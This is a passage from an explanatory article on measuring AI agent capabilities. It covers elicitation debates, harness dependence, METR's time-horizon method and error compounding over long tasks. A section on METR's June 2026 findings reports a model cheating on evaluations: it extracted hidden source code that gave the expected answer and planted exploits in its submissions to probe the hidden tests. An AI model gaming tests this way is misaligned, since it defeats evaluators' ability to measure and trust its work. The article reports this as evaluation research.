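The figure of three questions is probably too low, though. The researchers also gave the model 100 questions that compare two named things, where a guess should often be right. Without searching, it solved only six of them in 64 attempts. After further training on 200 worked examples, it solved 67, still without searching, and its score on the two-fact questions rose from 3 to 20. The training probably fixed the original model's frequent failure to give a usable answer when it couldn't search, since so few examples can hardly have taught it the facts behind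 new questions. With up to five searches, the retrained model solved 73 of the two-fact questions, so the rise from 20 to 73 is a fairer estimate of what the searches added.

Zhai and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. After such training, the model solved five two-fact questions that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, and no longer solved one that it had solved before. They conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three, so changes of about this size can happen by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time will also fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so it may already have been able to solve the five questions before training. Their analysis finds that the training mostly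 made the model use its existing strategies in different proportions, which sounds closer to bringing out an ability than to creating one.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing tools, prompts and agent software. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase the computation used for training to get the same improvement. To calculate it:

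1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, and measure its score with the enhancement.
2. Find the amount *C*′ that developers would need to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement.
3. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*.

One of their examples is Toolformer, the Meta system that learned to make single tool calls. It had 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With its tools, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Since GPT-3 still scored lower, the gain is at least the ratio of the two:

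*C*′/*C* > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21

Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. But the gain depended on the task. Its translation tool did not significantly improve translation, so the gain there was about 1.

GPT-3.5 running in LATS, the agent that explores alternative solutions, beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval's short programming problems. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much computation to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to increasing training computation more than tenfold, although LATS used about 80 times as much computation per answer. Kapoor and colleagues later found that simply retrying did about as well as the best agents on the same benchmark, so much of this gain may have come from repeated attempts.

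These estimates are dated because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers instead of running experiments. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

The measure has a more basic limit, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. If no model could do a task without the enhancement, there is no *C*′ to calculate. However well developers train a model, it can't edit a file without a tool or know that someone renamed a setting after its training ended. The paper therefore gives no figure for many of the agents it discusses. The compute-equivalent gain suits the elicitation view because it assumes a bigger model could have done the task without the enhancement.

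### The "unhobbling" argument

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based part of a forecast on the elicitation view. He argued that models have large latent abilities but are "hobbled" in obvious ways. He compared how people had used language models until recently to making a person answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind. Letting the models write out their steps removed that handicap. He also cited METR's results for GPT-4 on agent tasks, which rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% for the released version and nearly 40% with later training, tools and agent software.

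Aschenbrenner thought three main handicaps remained. Models knew nothing about the particular job or company, they could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, and they could not use a computer as a person does. He expected that removing these handicaps would turn chatbots into something like a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027, possibly with underlying models not much better than GPT-4. He acknowledged that this might not work and might leave people with "merely expert chatbots".

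His prediction about longer thinking has held up best. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their mistakes and make plans. OpenAI released o1 later that year, and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks has since become a standard way to train agents. Models can now operate computers, but not yet reliably. Claude Fable 5.1 completed fewer than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 under strict scoring. That is well short of what a remote worker can do, although his forecast runs to the end of 2027.

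The idea that GPT-4 itself was close to being a capable agent has held up less well. On WebArena, a better harness raised GPT-4's score by about 9 points, perhaps by bringing out some unused ability, but replacing GPT-4 with Gemini 3 Pro in that harness added another 28. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from software in which one model plans, another proposes solutions and another criticises them, but current coding agents do very well in a plain loop.

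Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that "unhobbling" always included more training, and the rise METR reported from 5% to nearly 40% came partly from retraining. But including training makes the argument harder to test. If months of reinforcement learning count as removing a handicap, almost any improvement in a model could be described as bringing out an ability it already had.

### Low and high effort with the same model

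*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much elicitation mattered for earlier models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's own simple harness, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

The simple system and the best ones were all agents with tools, so this does not compare a loop with no loop. The simple one had two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages per task. The best systems typically used more computation for each task and had prompts written for the benchmark, with separate instructions for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Extra attempts alone could explain a good part of the gap, since an agent often fails a task on one try and solves it on another. However, a real system would also have to recognise which try was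 right.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months before that date, solved 76.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, more than 20 points above the low-elicitation forecast. The researchers had warned that they left out the growth in reasoning at run time, which probably explains much of the gap.

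### Taking the loop away

In August 2026, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues compared coding models with and without a loop in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Each of the 359 tasks was to write one missing function in Django, a widely used Python project, and the project's own tests checked the answer. They tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and versions of each, called SWE-agent-LM, that were further trained on records of agents fixing bugs.

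| Model | No loop | Loop of up to 10 steps | Loop of up to 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.92% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.85% | 24.51% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.07% | 8.59% | Not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.57% | 39.62% | 63.51% |

The smaller agent-trained model scored 52.92% before agent training, with no loop. After the training, its score fell, and it often wrapped its answers in the tags that an agent harness expects, so the grading software couldn't read them. Adding a ten-step loop seems to have quadrupled the lower score, but it recovered less than half of what the model had lost on this task.

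The larger agent-trained model scored 27 points lower in the ten-step loop than without a loop, mainly because it had to use steps to get information that the no-loop prompt already included. That prompt contained the whole source file with the function missing. In the loop, the model received only the file's location and had to open the file, write the function and submit it before its steps ran out. With 75 steps, it came within about three points of its no-loop score, a difference of 11 functions out of 359.

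This makes the result a poor guide to tasks where nobody knows which file matters. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to find the bug itself, the same agent training raised the 32B model's published score from 7.0% to 40.2%. Without a loop, the training raised the model's score on missing functions by only 2.5 points and lowered its score on repairing broken functions from 47.4% to 40.1%. Unfamiliar code can't explain the difference, since 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django.

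The training therefore seems to have taught the model to work in a loop without teaching it to write better code. Supporters of the elicitation view can say the training gave an existing coding ability a new use. But searching a project and deciding when to submit are also abilities, and the model was much worse at them before the training.

### Models trained for one harness

Once developers train a model on records from a particular harness, the two become hard to separate. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four such open models in four harnesses. One, a model from the company Nebius trained on records from OpenHands, scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The table shows its scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after that training.

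| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

The model improved in every harness, but much of the improvement depended on working in a familiar one.

A second model, SWE-Lego, fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, lower than before its training. OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. The model could presumably still fix bugs, which makes this a very clear case for the elicitation view. However, the combined system of SWE-Lego and OpenCode still can't fix many bugs.

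Thangarajah and colleagues argue that all four harnesses run a similar loop, so the trained models have the ability to work in any of them and lack only familiarity with each harness's conventions, especially for planning. Their evidence for the role of planning is weaker, since having the Nebius model write a plan first recovered only 2.2 of the 14 points it had lost in OpenCode. Tuning on agent records also doesn't explain all the variation between harnesses, because the model underlying SWE-Lego scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent before any such tuning.

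Other work confirms that the problem is common. *Orchard* (2026) reports that OpenSWE-32B scored 62.4% in the harness used for its training, 54.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI.

Training in several harnesses can help. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there, but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised its Codex score from 12.2% to 32.5%, though Codex was then one of the harnesses it had trained in. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training across many harnesses especially strengthens skills such as recovering from errors and tracking a task's state. But variety is not always enough. One model that Thangarajah and colleagues tested had trained on records in several formats, and its score still fell from 50.5% in OpenHands to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.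 In *Harness-S* (2026), a small model still outperformed models trained with other methods when moved to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in its original harness.

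## How long a task can agents complete?

A benchmark stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR tries to avoid both problems by estimating an agent's time horizon, the length of task that METR expects the agent to complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human. METR's chart of these horizons may be the best-known evidence that agents are improving quickly.

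### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the organisation's measurements, describes the method:

1. *Time people.* METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task's human time is two hours.
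2. *Run the agent.* A harness, such as a ReAct loop, runs the model on each task six times. Software scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs that cheated.
3. *Fit a curve.* METR finds the S-shaped "logistic" curve that best predicts success from the logarithm of human time.
4. *Read off the horizon.* The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

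Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve as

log( *p*(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that the agent completes a task with human time *t*, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log odds. A more able agent has a higher *α*, and the log odds fall by *β* each time the human time doubles. The log odds are zero when the probability of success is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

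Suppose that *t* is in minutes and the fit for some agent gives *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or just over two hours, and the rest of the curve looks like this:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 35% |
| 512 minutes | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be about 26 minutes. The 99% horizon would be under 40 seconds, but METR doesn't report it because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

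Human time measures how difficult the task is, so the agent in this example doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of a professional's job. The people METR timed were new to the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's or a freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the code. The tasks come from three technical fields and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that software can't score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

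METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From minutes to hours

In March 2025, METR reported in its first paper on the method that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates in minutes.

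| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

On the newer suite, the horizon grew about ninetyfold in less than three years, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Most of this growth probably comes from the models rather than the software around them. METR's plain harnesses did about as well as commercial coding agents, and moving all the tests to different evaluation software only lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 to 270 minutes.

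The choice of tasks had a larger effect on the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, because estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. METR thinks the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

### Running out of long tasks

METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the agent often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models soon solved many of them. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything, its estimated success rate falls to 50% at a length beyond most of the data, and a few results can change that estimate a lot. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

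METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the next model, Claude Mythos 5, and couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do. But the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task.

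Later that month, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored runs that involved cheating.

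| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate.

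Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success gives credit for something no user wanted. Excluding cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR didn't regard any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

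### The November 2026 update

METR released a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some open-ended tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how much public models could speed up AI research and development.

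On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that agents can complete has kept growing. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of seven months. Some news coverage compares the new rate with an "original" doubling time of four months, but that figure matches METR's later estimate for models released since 2023, not the March 2025 result.

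The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had included a similar test, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

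Models have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR's researchers would need for their own work.

Agents probably do worse on open-ended tasks because reinforcement learning depends on checking each attempt. Tests can check code quickly, but the value of a research direction may not be clear for months. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whose earlier work compared agents with simple retries, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the weaker results on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed to understand them.

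METR has seen the same unevenness in individual models. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a constrained version of an AI research competition. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic was able to review and edit the evaluation's text before METR approved it.

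The new figures also have weaknesses. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the suite are estimates, and the suite has only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The working-week figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

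### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of *t*, the time a human takes to complete a task, makes the task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a flexible curve that never falls and is the same for every model, and fitted its shape to the data.

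The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for an agent than a 3-minute one. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's version also predicted the results of held-out tasks better than METR's.

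This criticism applies mostly to the early part of the chart. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes is in the flat stretch, so some of the rapid growth that followed may reflect fairly small gains in ability. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that point METR's assumption seems roughly right, at least for task lengths the old suite covered well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

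The exact shape of the curve may matter less than its critics fear. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It compared the logistic curve with one in which the success rate falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar time horizons. But neither explains why agents fail, and the paper describes METR's curve as a convenient summary of the data.

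### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a person needs for each task as an exact number, but it is often little better than a guess. Typically, about four people attempted a task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only five under timed conditions.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the horizons to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages only successful attempts, and accounting for the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time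 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by a factor of two, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is affected only if the proportional error changes with task length. Suppose the correct time is proportional to *t*^*k*, where *t* is METR's figure. Each doubling of the measured horizon is then *k* doublings of the true horizon, so the true doubling time is the measured one divided by *k*. If experts overestimate the time for longer tasks by larger factors and *k* is 0.8, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a true one of 4.5 months.

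The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. Then *k* would be above 1, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this. Because the times for the longest tasks in both suites are estimates, such an error could be sizeable without anyone knowing, but it would have to be very large for the apparent exponential growth to be stagnation.

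### Neat tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy. The March 2025 paper scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like difficult real-world work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. The article argues that this should have been the headline result.

METR concedes much of this, saying that its tasks are cleaner than economically valuable work and that agents did worse on the messier ones. It also says that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It adds that time horizons in other domains followed similar exponential trends from different starting points. A low score in early 2025 is evidence about the level of ability at that time, but we can't infer from it how quickly agents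 have improved on messy tasks since.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, makes a stronger case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from inside AI companies. Naam compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's tasks with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, so the estimates would be roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively.

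Naam, not METR, derived these estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the conversion adds error. METR also says it expects differences of several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and this gap is within that range. Naam's data are a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of what an agent can do for an employee, but they don't contradict METR's results on METR's tasks.

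His other finding, which would be more damaging if it holds, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If the horizon on ordinary work were a constant fraction of the horizon on METR's tasks, agents would still reach any given horizon on ordinary work, just later. If that fraction keeps shrinking, the doubling time on METR's tasks is a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Four months at one company is too short a period to tell which is happening.

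### Longer tasks or better steps?

The horizon could grow because agents have become better at the skills long tasks require, such as keeping track of progress and recovering from mistakes. It could also grow because they make fewer mistakes at each step. If an agent has the same small chance of failing the task in each minute's worth of human work, halving that chance doubles its horizon, even if the agent gains no new skill at long tasks.

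*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't show that an agent's risk of failure declines as it gets further into a task. Some analysts have drawn that conclusion because success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would predict, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

Suppose an agent has a constant 10% risk of failure per minute on half of its tasks and a constant 1% risk on the other half. Its average success rate on ten-minute tasks is 63%, which looks like a risk of nearly 5% a minute. The success rate falls from 27% on one-hour tasks to 15% on two-hour tasks, which looks like a risk of only 1% a minute. The apparent risk drops because the agent fails almost all of the riskier tasks at these lengths, so nearly all of its successes come from the safer ones.

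Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result about 3% of the time. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data, where all the runs in a set had the same result in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

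An agent's success seems to depend more on which task it gets than on luck. A task that takes an expert a day usually has more steps than a ten-minute task, and harder ones, and METR's method doesn't separate the effects of number and difficulty. The agent still has to connect the steps, since METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. The growth in task length from minutes to a working week is therefore strong evidence that agents can complete much longer chains of dependent work, whether they got better at handling more steps or harder ones.

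Zhao argues that separating the two would require running the same task at two lengths and comparing results on the shared part. He did this with two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which software could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer version also put longer lists of data in the prompt, and these accounted for the largest part of the loss, about half for one model.

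## Do errors build up over many steps?

A well-known argument concludes that language models can't do work that takes a person a week, because it has too many steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" models write one token at a time.) Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then completes *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time over 100 steps, and about once in 23,000 attempts over 1,000 steps.

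The multiplication is correct. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same formula, points out its simplifying assumptions: every step is equally likely to go wrong, an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and the model never corrects itself. Real agents break all of these assumptions, so they sometimes do better than the formula predicts and sometimes worse.

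### Catching mistakes

The bill-splitting agent described earlier made a bad edit, saw the test fail and fixed it. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability *e* at each step, but notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors. Its chance of success over *n* steps is then

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
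|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Its chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a fixed repair rate delays LeCun's problem but doesn't remove it.

The formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that repairs take no effort and that all errors are equally easy to notice. A crash is obvious, but a misread instruction may go unnoticed until a customer complains. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), examines transcripts of failed runs and reports that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. They still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where recovery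 is hardest.

### A half-life for agents

METR's data also allow a test of how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted them with the simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The 50% time horizon *h* is then a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

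*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord judged that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

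The model is discouraging for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent's 90% horizon, the length of task it completes 90% of the time, would be a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Human success rates did not fit the same curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant risk of failure would give 0.4%. (Ord's article gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours.) People may have done better than predicted because they are better at correcting mistakes. Ord also notes that the data combine stronger and weaker performers, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

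In February 2026 he abandoned the constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. For every model, *k* was below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37.

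The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. The table compares three curves for the previous section's example agent, which had a 128-minute horizon.

| Curve | Success on a 512-minute task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 6% | 41 minutes | 1 minute 51 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 23% | 26 minutes | 38 seconds |
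| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 20% | 19 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but in one case Ord gives, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that the 99% horizon is "deeply uncertain", though much useful work would need that level of reliability.

### Some tasks are riskier than others

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a *k* below 1 even if the agent doesn't become safer as it goes on, as the previous section explained. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao shows how strong the effect can be. Fitting a Weibull curve to simulated tasks that each have a constant risk gives a *k* of 0.53, which is lower than the typical value for real agents.

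Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which is evidence against a uniform error rate. Unequal error rates change LeCun's arithmetic. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 0.2% per step on half of its tasks and 1.8% on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the agent succeeds on 49% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its errors are concentrated in tasks that it would probably fail anyway.

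Repeated runs allow a stricter test. If each task has its own constant risk of failure over time, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This means that an agent's runs on the same task have more similar outcomes than constant risk predicts, even when the risk differs between tasks.

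One explanation is that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord's second article suggests. Another is that longer tasks are harder per minute from the start. METR's data can't distinguish between them, because no task in the data appears at two different lengths. A failed run often means the agent can't do the task, so trying again will help the user less than it would if failures were bad luck.

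### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues removed most sources of difficulty except length. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan to do this.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that likelihood would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed correct for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn hardly differed.

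The compounding formula explains why such small differences matter. Solving *p*ⁿ = *s* for *n* gives the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% success rate, the results are:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a single-step benchmark score, but it multiplies by ten the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. The formula LeCun used to argue that language models are doomed therefore also implies that slow progress on short questions can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks agents can complete.

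In the experiment, though, accuracy per step fell as the conversation went on. The researchers considered two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. Very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors all the models made, including the very large ones. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They argue that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. LeCun's formula assumes that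 errors are independent, so it underestimates how hard self-conditioning makes long tasks.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 as before, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to answer correctly instead of continuing a pattern. The setup also removed their reasoning from previous turns, so they worked out each turn afresh. Models without reasoning improved when the researchers deleted old turns, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly. A harness that removes failed attempts from the history may therefore improve accuracy as well as save money.

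Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed with four numbers. When 80% accuracy was required, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions.

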